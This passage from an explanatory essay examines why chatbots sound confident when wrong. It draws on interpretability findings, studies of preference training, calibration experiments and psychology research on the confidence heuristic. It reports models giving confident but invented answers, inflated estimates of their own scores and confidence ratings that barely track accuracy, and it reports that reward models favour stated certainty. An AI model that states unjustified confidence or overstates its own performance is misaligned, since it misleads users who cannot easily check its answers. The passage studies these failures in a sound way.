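Here C is the number of groups and p(cᵢ | x) is the probability of group i given the question x. If all the answers mean the same thing, there is one group with a probability of 1, and the entropy is 0. If the answers fall into five equally likely groups, the entropy is log 5, or about 1.6. This method would have caught the chatbot that gave three different titles for Adam Kalai's dissertation, but it would miss one that gave the same wrong title every time.

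The last method is to ask the model how sure it is. Anyone can do this, but the reply is also generated text. The model's internal state may influence the confidence rating it gives, but nothing forces that rating to match the token probabilities. In the medical study, the models gave ratings in multiples of five that hardly varied from question to question.

Studies that use different methods can reach opposite conclusions about the same model. The review *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication* (2025) gives this as one reason findings conflict on whether models can tell what they don't know. The Association for Psychological Science's *Teaching Metacognition in Humans Versus Artificial Intelligence* also notes that poor confidence ratings may partly reflect a failure to communicate uncertainty, rather than a lack of any internal signal.

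### The "can't answer" circuit

A model can also express doubt by declining to answer. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traces how this happens inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model. The researchers built a more readable stand-in for the model out of "features", units of internal activity that often correspond to a recognisable concept. They worked out which features strengthen or suppress others, then tested these findings by turning features up or down in the real model.

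In one example, researchers tested a model with Michael Batkin, a name it doesn't recognise. When they gave it the bare text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it continued with "Pickleball", the sort of guess that pretraining produces. When they asked the same thing as a chat question, its reply was an apology for not finding a record of him.

The difference comes from a group of "can't answer" features. The chat format activates them, so the model abstains by default, and an unfamiliar name activates them further. But when the question is about Michael Jordan, features for familiar people and known answers suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model replies "Basketball".

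Lindsey and colleagues produced hallucinations by interfering with this mechanism. When they activated the "known answer" features during the Batkin question, the model named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. When they suppressed those features during the Jordan question, the model sometimes answered with words such as "Hypothetical".

The same thing can happen without any interference. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he didn't write. The model declined to answer the same question about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher who co-authored the study.

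Karpathy's name had weakly activated some of the "known answer" features, which inhibited the "can't answer" features. When the researchers suppressed the "known answer" features strongly enough, the model declined this question too. Apparently the model could recognise his name but not recall a paper he had written. Once it had started with "One notable paper by Andrej Karpathy is", it had to continue with a title, and a famous deep-learning paper was plausible. The finished sentence doesn't show how weakly the "known answer" features were active.

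If this account is right, the riskiest questions are about people and things famous enough for the model to recognise but whose details it hasn't learned. A name the model doesn't recognise is safer because it leaves the default in place. *Do I Know This Entity?* reports similar internal signals for whether a model recognises an athlete or a film.

The evidence comes from a handful of cases in one old model. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that their published examples are successes. Some of their tests went against the account. Activating the "unknown name" features did not make the model decline the Jordan question, and most interventions had to be much stronger than the natural activity to have an interesting effect. They conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

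### How preference training affects tone

OpenAI argues that accuracy tests reward a model for answering at all. Preference training also shapes how the answer sounds. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of replies and choose the better one. A second program, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. Developers then train the language model to write replies that the reward model scores highly. If people tend to reject hedged replies, the language model learns to leave hedges out, even when they are warranted.

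Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, found signs of this in 2023 chatbots. They put 284 multiple-choice questions to nine models from the GPT, LLaMA-2 and Claude families. With an ordinary prompt, only 5% of the answers expressed any certainty or doubt. With prompts that asked for reasoning or a level of certainty, 20% contained a firm phrase such as "I'm confident" and 14% contained a hedge. The firm answers were wrong 47% of the time and the hedged ones 68% of the time, so the phrases gave some indication of accuracy, but much less than "I'm confident" suggests.

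In the GPT and LLaMA-2 families, models without preference training used more hedges than firm phrases, and models with it did the opposite. Zhou and colleagues then gave an open reward model questions about capital cities, with replies containing only an opening such as "I think it's". The reward model gave plain openings an average score of 4.03, firm ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86.

In the data used to train that reward model, people slightly disfavoured firm phrases, although the researchers had expected them to prefer such phrases. Firm phrases appeared in 2.95% of the rejected texts and 2.72% of the chosen ones, and hedges appeared in 5.02% and 4.47%, respectively. In direct comparisons, people preferred plain text to both. That fits how chatbots write, since they rarely say they are certain and mostly just state the answer.

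These differences are small, and hedged answers are wrong more often, so people may have rejected them for being bad answers rather than for being hedged. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* by keeping the answer the same. They added a line giving a confidence of 7 to 10 to one copy of a reply and 0 to 3 to another, then had reward models score both. The reward models consistently gave a higher score to the copy with the higher confidence, even when people had rejected the reply.

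Leng and colleagues also compared two language models before and after preference training. The models' confidence ratings covered much of a scale from 0 to 10 before the training and bunched near the top afterwards.

The same researchers then changed the reward so that high confidence paid off only for good answers:

r = r̂ + w × (r̂ − Δ) × (s − 0.5)

Here r̂ is the reward for the answer with its confidence rating removed, Δ is a running average of recent rewards, s is the stated confidence from 0 to 1, and w is a weight set to 2. If an answer scores 1 point above average, a stated confidence of 0.9 adds 2 × 1 × 0.4 = 0.8 points. If the answer scores 1 point below average, the same confidence subtracts 0.8 points, while a confidence of 0.1 adds 0.8.

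Models trained this way had a smaller gap between stated confidence and accuracy, and similar or higher accuracy, than models trained normally. A related method, which corrects the reward model itself, reduced the gap on grade-school maths problems by 6.44 percentage points and raised accuracy by 2.73.

This is good evidence that preference training can cause overconfidence, because changing the reward changed the result. But the experiments used small open models and a confidence score at the end of each reply, so they don't show how much preference training contributes to the confident wording of large commercial chatbots.

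### Errors made with high internal confidence

In the cases described so far, the model was uncertain but its answer did not show it. Models also make some errors with very little internal uncertainty, and Simhi and colleagues found such errors even on questions the model could answer correctly.

The researchers first collected trivia questions that a model consistently answered correctly. They then put a short preamble before each question. In one version, a child asks for help with a big school project. In the other, two students called Alice and Bob are taking a hard test. The researchers kept the questions that the model now got wrong and measured its internal confidence in the wrong answers. The Alice and Bob preamble arguably invites mistakes, since it describes Alice as the smarter student and has Bob answer. The child's request doesn't invite mistakes in this way, but it produced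 the same pattern.

Simhi and colleagues separated confident answers from unconfident ones at the cutoff that minimized the total number of wrong answers above it and right answers below it. Among wrong answers to questions the model could otherwise answer, between 10% and 40% were still above the cutoff. This range does not apply to all hallucinations.

The confident errors recurred on the same questions more often than chance would predict. With Llama on one question set, 27% of the questions that produced a confident error under either preamble did so under both. For same-sized random sets of hallucinations, the overlap was about 4%. The larger Gemma-2-27B was about as confident in its errors as the 9-billion-parameter version, or slightly more so.

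Training a model to follow instructions seems to raise the probability it assigns to these errors. About 20% of them had a probability of 0.5 or higher in the base version of Mistral, while about 20% had a probability of 0.9 or higher in the instruction-tuned version. The later stages of training can therefore distort the model's internal probabilities as well as its wording.

Detectors based on uncertainty miss these errors because they flag only answers whose confidence falls below some cutoff, and these errors are above it. Raising the cutoff would catch more of them, but it would also flag more correct answers, many of which have low confidence. Asking again doesn't solve the problem, because a model that gives a wrong answer high probability tends to repeat it. Of the methods that Simhi and colleagues tried, repeated sampling missed the most hallucinations. The consistency check that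 Kalai and colleagues ran on Gemini 3 Pro has the same weakness, since about 9% of its answers were still wrong after two attempts had agreed.

A model can be confidently wrong even when it doesn't know the right answer. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* examines hallucinations that arise from superficial patterns in the training data, such as a link between surnames and nationalities. A model that has learned this link may confidently assign a person the nationality their surname suggests. The paper finds that larger models make these errors too, and that the errors persist even in models trained to decline questions. *HACK* (2025) classifies hallucinations separately by whether the model has the relevant knowledge and by how certain it is.

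The model's internal activity may still help detect these errors. In the published version of their paper, Simhi and colleagues add a method that examines this activity instead of the model's output probabilities, and it detects these errors better than existing methods. However, *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2026) finds that while one class of hallucination is easy to detect from internal activity, another looks much like the recall of a true fact. The false Karpathy paper may belong to the second class, since the model was drawing on a real association between Karpathy and deep learning.

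Simhi and colleagues tested models from 2024 with at most 27 billion parameters. The percentages may be quite different in the models of late 2026, but any detector that looks only for low confidence will still miss confident errors.

### Chatbots' estimates of their own performance

*Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025) tested whether chatbots can judge how well they have done on a whole task. The Carnegie Mellon University researchers gave chatbots and people the same tasks and asked them to estimate their scores before and after. In one task, they identified 20 quick hand-drawn sketches. In another, they answered 22 trivia questions by saying whether a number was higher or lower than a given value. Nobody received feedback on these answers. The table shows average scores.

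| Task | Participant | Correct | Estimate before | Estimate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 sketches | People | 12.38 | 13.10 | 12.87 |
| 20 sketches | ChatGPT-4 | 12.50 | 13.23 | 16.07 |
| 20 sketches | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.93 | 10.03 | 14.40 |
| 22 trivia questions | People | 11.52 | 11.15 | 9.69 |
| 22 trivia questions | ChatGPT-4o | 13.81 | 17.14 | 17.21 |
| 22 trivia questions | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 9.82 | 14.76 | 16.47 |
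| 22 trivia questions | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 16.16 | 14.11 | 15.06 |
| 22 trivia questions | Claude Haiku 3.5 | 13.16 | 14.76 | 13.69 |

Gemini recognised fewer than one sketch in 20 and afterwards estimated that it had got 14.40 right. Doing the task had made its estimate worse. This was a small model in mid-2024, when reading images was fairly new for chatbots, so its score is weak evidence about current models. The estimate is more interesting because it was almost unrelated to the score.

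Gemini's ratings of single guesses were slightly better. They ranked right guesses above wrong ones with a score of 0.74, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But Gemini made only about 28 correct guesses in 600, and Cash and colleagues advise scepticism about this result.

*AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, the university's own account by Bittel, reports that only the people seemed able to adjust their expectations afterwards, which is true of the sketches but not the trivia. On the trivia, both Claude models' estimates moved closer to their real scores, while the people, who had been about right beforehand, became too pessimistic.

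### When stated confidence is useful

Chatbots aren't always overconfident. Claude Sonnet 3.5 underestimated how well it did on the trivia questions. In another part of the Carnegie Mellon study, Gemini 1.0 Ultra predicted the winners in nine Oscar categories. It averaged 6.13 correct predictions, and its estimates of its own score also averaged 6.13. The match is partly luck, because high and low estimates cancelled out. In a typical run the estimate was off by 0.80, which was still closer than people's estimates of their own scores.

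Newer models do better on some tests. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, gave six sets of questions to eleven models, including OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Overall, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. Nearly all the models were underconfident on two of the easier sets, about science and reading comprehension.

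One of the six sets, LifeEval, asks a model to guess the age at which a person will die, given the person's sex and current minimum age. The model also states the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth, and the researchers compute the real probability from US life tables. The five reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, stated an average probability of 53.5%, compared with a real average of 54.2%. The six ordinary chat models stated 66.5%, compared with 52.8%. The old Claude Haiku 3 did worst, stating 79.8% when the real probability was 53.0%.

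This is the best evidence that a model's stated confidence can be accurate, but LifeEval is a favourable test. Its questions show how hard they are, because guessing within 1 year is harder than guessing within 20, whereas a question about an obscure person's birthday doesn't show whether the model has learned the date. The reasoning models were also mostly newer or more capable than the chat models, so reasoning may not be what helped.

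Even on LifeEval, confidence didn't fall as fast as accuracy when the questions got harder. On the hardest questions, the eleven models stated an average confidence of 34.2%, but the real probability that their answers were correct was 9.6%. Psychologists have long found the same pattern in people and call it the hard-easy effect. This is a problem because hallucinations are most likely on questions that are hard for the model.

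Models also differ in how readily they express uncertainty. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, the small LLaMA-2-7B and Claude Instant used more hedges than expressions of certainty. Google's current Gemini 4 models have low hallucination rates, which suggests that they often decline to answer when they lack the right answer. Models normally give a numerical estimate of their confidence only if the user asks for one.

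Cash recommends asking a model how confident it is when the question is important, and treating an admission of low confidence as a good sign that the answer can't be trusted. *Performance of the Large Language Models on the Chinese National Nurse Licensure Examination* suggests that this would catch few errors. GPT-4o rated its confidence below 8 on only 5 of 237 exam questions, and 4 of those 5 answers were wrong. It rated the other 232 answers at 8 or above, and 67 of them (29%) were wrong, barely below its 30% error rate on the whole exam.

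## Why people believe confident speakers

Readers who take a chatbot's confident wording as a sign of knowledge are following the confidence heuristic, a rule of thumb that predates chatbots. The evidence for it comes from experiments with financial advisers, courtroom witnesses and pairs of students.

*The Persuasive Power of Knowledge* (Pulford, Colman and colleagues, 2018) uses the example of two friends choosing between two restaurants to show why trusting the more confident speaker often works. Ava has heard from her sister that one restaurant is much better, and Ben knows nothing about either. Ava will probably state her preference more confidently, so Ben does well to go along with it even if she never mentions her sister. Relying on her confidence doesn't help Ben if she sounds just as confident when she knows nothing.

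### Two advisers with the same record

In *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, Price and Stone (2004) tested whether people prefer confidence even when it doesn't come with greater accuracy. In three experiments, college students compared two fictional financial advisers who estimated the chance that each of several stocks would rise. The "moderate" adviser was reasonably well calibrated, and the "extreme" adviser was overconfident.

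*Cheap talk and credibility* (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013) describes two advisers who always predicted that a stock would move in the same direction, but the extreme adviser stated 15 percentage points more confidence than the moderate one. If the moderate adviser gave a stock a 65% chance of rising, the extreme adviser gave it 80%. Both were right on 18 of the 24 stocks.

Students tended to prefer the extreme adviser in all three experiments. When asked whom they would rather hire, two thirds chose that adviser, according to Wake Forest University's *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors*. In the second and third experiments, the advisers' confidence also affected how knowledgeable they seemed to the students. In the third, it affected how many correct predictions the students thought each adviser had made, although the true numbers were identical. The students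 therefore misjudged the track record that should have shown them the confidence was unjustified.

The students' preference for the extreme adviser can be read more charitably. On the 18 stocks that both advisers got right, the extreme adviser's percentage was closer to what happened. Someone who compared the advisers stock by stock would have seen the extreme one do better three times out of four, and might not have noticed that this adviser's misses were also worse. Price and Stone suggest that the students may have liked the extreme judgments because they were easier to tell apart. The students also don't seem to have had any money at stake, so they had little reason to keep a careful count.

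### What an error does to a confident witness

In other experiments, people punished overconfidence. Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007) showed in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* that an error hurts a witness's credibility more when the witness was confident about it.

*Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error* (Jarrett, 2007) describes a study in which 48 students each read one of four versions of a courtroom transcript. The key witness was either absolutely sure or admitted to being uncertain. In half the versions, the witness made a mistake, saying that a campus thief had left the victim's room an hour and a half earlier than the victim said. Students found the confident witness more credible than the uncertain one when neither made the mistake, but less credible when both did. An uncertain prosecution witness who made the mistake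 was as likely to bring about a guilty verdict as a confident witness who made none.

In the other study, 103 people judged two witnesses who gave conflicting accounts of a car accident. At first, they believed the confident witness. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about their own activities earlier that day, they found the hesitant one more credible. Although these errors had nothing to do with the accident, participants apparently used them to judge how far to trust each witness's confidence in general.

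The calibration hypothesis holds that people find speakers credible when their confidence matches their accuracy, not simply when they are confident. *The benefits of knowing what you know (and what you don't)* (MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney, 2008) adds that people assume confidence is a valid sign of accuracy until they get evidence against it. Without such evidence, both the calibration hypothesis and the confidence heuristic predict that people will believe the confident speaker.

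### When checking is free, impossible or expensive

Sah and colleagues suspected that the two groups of experiments differed in how easily participants could check the speaker. They asked 184 people, nearly all students, to estimate the weights of ten strangers from head-and-shoulders photographs. Accurate estimates earned tickets in a lottery for $100 prizes. After making a first estimate, participants saw a fictional adviser's estimate and could revise their own. The researchers said the adviser had seen a full-body picture, which gave participants a good reason to listen.

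Confident advisers stated 95% confidence on average and hesitant ones 30%. For the first five photographs, an adviser was either right every time or wrong every time, and participants learned the true weight after each one. At the end, they rated the adviser on six statements about qualities such as competence and reliability. The researchers also calculated how far each participant had moved towards the advice:

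persuasiveness = |final estimate − first estimate| / |advice − first estimate|

A score of 0 means that the participant ignored the advice, and 1 means that they adopted it completely.

In a follow-up study, 377 people did the task with five photographs. Some found out for free whether the adviser had been right, some never found out, and some could pay to find out. The table gives the average credibility ratings, on a scale of 1 to 5, made by participants in both studies who got free feedback.

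| Adviser | First study | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Right and confident | 4.00 | 4.41 |
| Right and hesitant | 3.67 | 4.27 |
| Wrong and confident | 2.23 | 2.39 |
| Wrong and hesitant | 2.84 | 2.98 |

As the calibration hypothesis predicts, advisers who were confident and wrong did worst in both studies. Among advisers who were right, the hesitant ones did only slightly worse than the confident ones, and in the follow-up that difference could have been chance. In the first study, participants moved their estimates 84% of the way towards those of accurate advisers and 54% of the way towards those of inaccurate ones, and the advisers' confidence made no significant difference.

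The pattern changed when feedback was missing or cost something. This table gives the average persuasiveness of confident and hesitant advisers in the follow-up.

| Feedback on the adviser's accuracy | Confident adviser | Hesitant adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| None | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| Available for a price | 0.77 | 0.54 |

The difference in the top row isn't statistically significant, but the other two are. Without feedback, participants adopted the confident adviser's estimate almost completely. They also gave right and wrong advisers the same average score for accuracy, so they couldn't tell which advisers to follow.

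Participants' credibility ratings also did not match how far they followed the advice. They gave confident, accurate advisers a credibility rating of 4.41 when they could see the accuracy and 3.54 when they could not, but they moved about as far towards the advice in both cases (0.84 and 0.89). Surveys that ask people how much they trust a source may therefore understate how closely they follow it.

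Participants who had to pay for feedback usually didn't buy it. This was often reasonable, because feedback cost one lottery ticket and a photograph could earn at most two. But the price was the same for every adviser, and 53% of participants with a hesitant adviser bought feedback at least once, compared with 35% of those with a confident one. Confidence made people less likely to check, even though they would have learned more from a single miss by an adviser who claimed 95% than by one who claimed 30%.

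People who never bought feedback moved 83% of the way towards the advice of confident advisers and 42% of the way towards that of hesitant ones. Among people who bought feedback, the adviser's confidence made no difference. But people chose whether to buy feedback, so buying it may not explain the difference between the groups.

Price and Stone's students did get feedback, but to use it they had to track the accuracy of two advisers over 24 stocks. The advisers were also only 15 points apart in confidence, compared with 65 points in the weight-guessing studies. The effort involved can also limit how well people use calibration, and *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration* provides direct evidence of this. In four experiments, adults marked down badly calibrated speakers, while children aged 5 and 6 did not. When the adults had to do a second task at the same time, they also became worse at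 using calibration.

### Correcting for a known exaggerator

People who notice that a speaker exaggerates still have to decide how much to trust the speaker's next confident statement. Stanciu and Fiser (2022), in *Do humans recalibrate the confidence of advisers*, give the example of two classmates who both scored 70% on a maths test. Anna had expected 100% and Emma 60%. Now Anna is 90% sure she can solve a new equation, and Emma is 70% sure. Correcting for their past errors puts Anna's chance at about 60% and Emma's at about 80%, so Emma is the better person to ask.

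Stanciu and Fiser tested whether people make this correction. Sixty participants watched two fictional players pick out an alien from two pictures and state their confidence, over 120 rounds. The participants saw the right answer after every round and a summary of each player's accuracy and average confidence every 30 rounds. They then bet on rounds in which the players disagreed. They couldn't see the pictures, so they had only the players' answers and confidence to go on.

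Participants evidently learned which player was right more often, but they did not correct for exaggerated confidence. In one pairing, a calibrated player and an overconfident player were right equally often. The best strategy was to subtract about 15 points from the overconfident player's stated confidence. Participants subtracted almost nothing on average, although they varied widely. When the calibrated player was paired with an underconfident one, participants should have added about 15 points to the underconfident player's stated confidence, but they slightly favored the calibrated player instead. In a control pairing, where the players were equally confident but one was more accurate, participants adjusted by about 13 points, which was close to ideal.

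Each pairing had only about 30 participants, and Stanciu and Fiser want the result replicated. Still, this was an easy version of the problem, because the players' bias was constant and the researchers kept showing the evidence for it.

More recent work also finds that people interpret confidence crudely but still respond to hesitation. *The Role of Adviser Confidence during Advice-Taking* (Woo, 2025) reports five experiments in which people paid limited attention to whether an adviser's wording fit the kind of uncertainty in the situation. In other experiments, participants often became less sure of an answer when an adviser agreed with it hesitantly, especially if the adviser was an expert and the participant had been much more confident than the adviser. Hesitation can therefore be a useful warning even when the adviser agrees.

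Some people don't follow the heuristic. *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* reports that reflective thinkers see moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones, unless the situation seems highly certain. It also finds that an adviser who is sure about some predictions and doubtful about others can seem more expert than one who is always sure.

### When confidence is good evidence

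Following confident speakers is a sensible rule when the speaker and listener want the same outcome, one knows more than the other, and people generally express confidence in proportion to what they know. Pulford and colleagues take these conditions from an earlier mathematical analysis by Thomas and McFadyen. A used-car dealer who promises that a car will last five more years knows more than the customer but has different interests, so the customer has reason to ignore the dealer's confidence.

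Pulford and colleagues tested the rule under favourable conditions. In their first experiment, 28 pairs of students tried to identify a suspect from nine photographs. Each student had a computer-made likeness of the suspect that the other could not see. In the key trials, one likeness was good and the other resembled nobody in particular. The pair talked, and then each chose a face. Both earned 40p if they agreed on the right face, 20p if they agreed on a wrong one, and nothing if they disagreed.

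The student with the good likeness persuaded the other on 61% of trials, and the student with the poor likeness did so on 32%. In a pilot study without discussion, people with poor likenesses picked the right face only 7% of the time. Students with poor likenesses picked it 60% of the time after talking to a better-informed partner. The better-informed students did slightly worse after discussion, picking the right face on 66% of trials, compared with 73% in the pilot.

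When simple shapes replaced faces, students had less to discuss and the effect was much stronger. In an experiment with 82 people, the better-informed partner prevailed on 86% of trials and the other on 8%. The last experiment, with 78 people, compared face-to-face conversation with typed messages in Slack, a workplace chat program. The researchers expected typed messages to work less well because they lack gestures and tone of voice, but found no significant difference.

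Typed text still shows who proposes an answer first, and even cooperative partners can mistake that readiness for knowledge. Students with strong evidence proposed an answer first on 73% of trials, but students who went first also tended to get their way when their evidence was weak. Among students with weak evidence, those who were more dominant and less open-minded were also more persuasive.

Eyewitness research likewise suggests that confidence can indicate accuracy. Wixted and Wells (2017) conclude that when police test a witness's memory properly, initial identifications made with high confidence are surprisingly accurate and those made with low confidence are error-prone.

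Vullioud, Clément and colleagues (2017) argue in *Confidence as an expression of commitment* that speakers who express confidence commit themselves to their message. If the message turns out to be unreliable, they suffer consequences, often a damaged reputation. This risk discourages people from sounding sure without good grounds, which gives listeners a reason to accept confident messages.

In experiments by Vullioud and colleagues, participants got the same advice from a confident and an unconfident person, and were more likely to follow the confident one. When the advice proved bad, they came to trust the unconfident person more. Participants could simply have been learning who was reliable, so the researchers also let them choose an adviser for being competent instead of confident. After bad advice, trust in the confident adviser fell further than trust in the competent one. This fits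 the idea that people treat confidence as a promise and resent speakers who break it.

The penalty also depends on whether the speaker had good grounds for the claim. *Speaker trustworthiness* (Pozzi and Mazzarella, 2023) describes a witness who confidently identifies the wrong passenger because the right one has an identical twin, and another who names the right passenger but, as camera footage shows, could not have seen the person's face. In the paper's experiments, speakers who were confident and wrong regained trust if they had strong evidence, and those who were confident and right lost trust if their evidence was weak.

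### How much a confident tone should count

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much a listener should learn from confidence:

P(right | sure) = P(sure | right) × P(right) / [P(sure | right) × P(right) + P(sure | wrong) × P(wrong)]

P(right) is the chance that the speaker is right, before the listener hears how sure they sound, and P(right | sure) is the chance after the speaker sounds sure. P(sure | right) and P(sure | wrong) are how often the speaker sounds sure when right and when wrong.

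Imagine two colleagues who are each right 80% of the time. The candid one sounds sure in 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. The blusterer sounds sure in 95% of right answers and 90% of wrong ones. Over 100 answers, this gives:

| | Candid colleague | Blusterer |
|---|---|---|
| Right and sounds sure | 72 | 76 |
| Wrong and sounds sure | 6 | 18 |
| Right and hesitates | 8 | 4 |
| Wrong and hesitates | 14 | 2 |
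| Chance of being right when sounding sure | 92% | 81% |
| Chance of being right when hesitating | 36% | 67% |

When the candid colleague sounds confident, the chance that the claim is correct rises from 80% to 92%, but it rises only to 81% when the blusterer does. A listener who assumes the blusterer is just as candid will overestimate that chance by 11 percentage points.

The calculation depends on the ratio of P(sure | right) to P(sure | wrong). For the candid colleague it is 0.9/0.3, or 3. An 80% chance of being right means odds of 4 to 1, and multiplying by 3 gives 12 to 1, or 92%. For the blusterer the ratio is about 1.06, so the odds hardly change. A speaker's confidence is informative only if it is rarer in wrong answers than in right ones, no matter how often the speaker sounds sure.

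The same mistake leads to a larger error on harder questions. If both colleagues are right only half the time, a confident answer has a 75% chance of being right if it comes from the candid colleague and 51% if it comes from the blusterer. A listener who mistakes the blusterer for the candid colleague overestimates that chance by 24 percentage points.

### What changes in a chat with a language model

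None of the experiments above involved a language model. We can infer from them that the heuristic should serve people worse in a chat with a model than in a conversation with a colleague, and experiments with AI advice can test this inference.

Reputation restrains a chatbot less than it restrains a person. A colleague who confidently gives bad advice risks losing the listener's trust, and so has a reason to be more careful next time. A user who catches a chatbot inventing a reference may stop believing it, but the model will normally sound just as confident to the next user. Reputation still affects the product as a whole, but slowly, because the company can lose customers and train the next version differently. A training reward that subtracts points for confident errors, like the one Leng and colleagues tested, is a closer substitute for the colleague's risk of losing trust.

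Many errors are also hard to see. People often ask a chatbot about things they don't know, which puts them in the position of Sah's participants who had no feedback or had to pay for it. When a program crashes on its first run, the user can see that something is wrong without checking further. Someone who reads that PGGB stands for "Perfect Guard Group Buy" has to look it up elsewhere to discover the error, and the confident wording may make that seem unnecessary.

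Chatbots also show less hesitation than people do. Pulford's students often waited for their partner to propose an answer when their own evidence was weak. A chatbot usually proposes one straight away, and the 2023 chatbots that Zhou and colleagues tested rarely expressed doubt unless prompted to. The typed format probably won't make readers more cautious, since students in the Slack experiment were as easily persuaded as those who met face to face.

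A chatbot also lacks the obvious conflict of interest that makes customers wary of a car dealer. It seems designed only to help, so readers see little reason to discount its confidence, even though preference training may have rewarded that confidence because people liked it.

On the nursing exam described earlier, GPT-4o gave high confidence ratings to nearly all its answers, right or wrong. It was only about 1.05 times as likely to give a high rating to a right answer as to a wrong one, almost the same ratio as the blusterer's. A reader who trusted a high rating as much as a candid colleague's word would have expected nearly 88% of the highly rated answers to be right, about 16 percentage points too high. These are numerical ratings from an older model, and the wording of ordinary answers may be more or less informative.

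## What happens when the confident speaker is a language model

Experiments with AI advice largely support the concern that people trust chatbots too readily. Readers overestimate how often chatbots are right and often make mistakes by following their advice. There is less evidence that the confident tone causes this, because most of these experiments kept the tone the same and varied something else.

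### What the model computes and what the reader believes

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared the internal confidence of three old models with the confidence people perceived when reading their answers. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions in a few words.

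For the exam questions, the researchers read off the probabilities the model gave to A, B, C and D. For the trivia, they showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and took the probability of "true". They then had the model explain its answer. In the first experiment, 122 people each read 40 of these explanations and estimated the chance that each answer was right, without seeing the model's probabilities.

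The researchers scored both kinds of confidence with the expected calibration error:

ECE = Σ (nₘ/N) × |confₘ − accₘ|

Expected calibration error measures how far readers' confidence in a model's answers is from the share of those answers that are right. To calculate it, researchers sort readers' estimates into bands by confidence. They find the absolute difference between average confidence and accuracy in each band, then average these differences, weighting each band by its share of the estimates. Suppose readers are 90% sure of half the answers, of which 60% are right, and 60% sure of the other half, of which 50% are right. The error is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.2.

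For all three models, readers' confidence had a much larger error than the model's internal confidence. On the exam questions, this was mainly because readers were too confident. In the experiments with GPT-3.5, readers' confidence was typically off by about 29 percentage points. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic were off by about as much (28.9 points) as people who didn't (29.2 points).

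The choice of questions probably explains part of this. Steyvers and colleagues deliberately spread the questions across all levels of the models' internal confidence, so the models got only 50% to 63% of them right, and readers had no way of knowing that. Someone used to a chatbot that is right 80% of the time would have looked overconfident here without misreading anything.

That objection doesn't apply to the other measure, which is how well people can tell right answers from wrong ones. It is the probability that people are more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

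| Model and questions | Internal confidence | Readers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, exam questions | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2, exam questions | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o, trivia | 0.781 | 0.592 |

Steyvers and colleagues call the difference between the columns the discrimination gap. Readers were only slightly better than chance at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, even though the model's own probabilities distinguished them fairly well.

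### Longer explanations and matched wording

In a second experiment with 179 new participants, the researchers varied how the models explained their answers. Each response began with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure", and gave a long explanation, a short one or none. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. Without an explanation, readers saw only a sentence such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]."

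Readers were more confident in answers with long explanations than in those with short ones, and least confident in those with none. The extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. They scored 0.54 on this with long explanations and 0.57 with none, a difference that could easily be chance. Steyvers and colleagues conclude that readers processed the explanations shallowly and used length as a cue.

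The wording also strongly affected readers' confidence, which was lowest after "I am not sure", higher after "I am somewhat sure" and highest after "I am sure". To estimate what would happen if a model's wording matched its internal confidence, the researchers kept only the ratings where the two happened to agree, such as a "not sure" explanation of an answer with low internal confidence. In those ratings, readers were better calibrated and better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

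This was a simulation, and nobody in the experiment used a model whose wording reliably tracked its confidence. People who used one might learn to rely on the wording more, or might stop noticing it.

The matched wording also didn't help participants answer the exam questions correctly. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answers to the same questions were right 39% of the time. Knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't help much when people have to answer anyway and don't know a better one.

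### Fewer people say "I don't know"

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested whether AI advice makes people less likely to decline to answer a question. Across five experiments, 3,132 people were asked six questions about visual details in films and could leave any of them blank.

The researchers chose details that online text rarely mentions, so that a language model would probably invent an answer. One question was what vehicle Monica drives in the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway*. The correct answer is a blue 2008 Toyota Aygo. Step 3.5 Flash, the model that supplied the advice, answered that it was a 2007 Fiat 500 and called it "a notable part of her character's practical and resourceful nature". Its answers to the six questions were almost always wrong.

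Newer models did better but still made mistakes. In July 2026, the researchers put the questions to GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The models were often right about the other five films, but all three got Monica's vehicle wrong. GPT-5.5's answer was a scooter, Gemini's was that she has no car of her own, and Claude's was a 2016 Toyota Auris, for which it cited an online database of cars in films.

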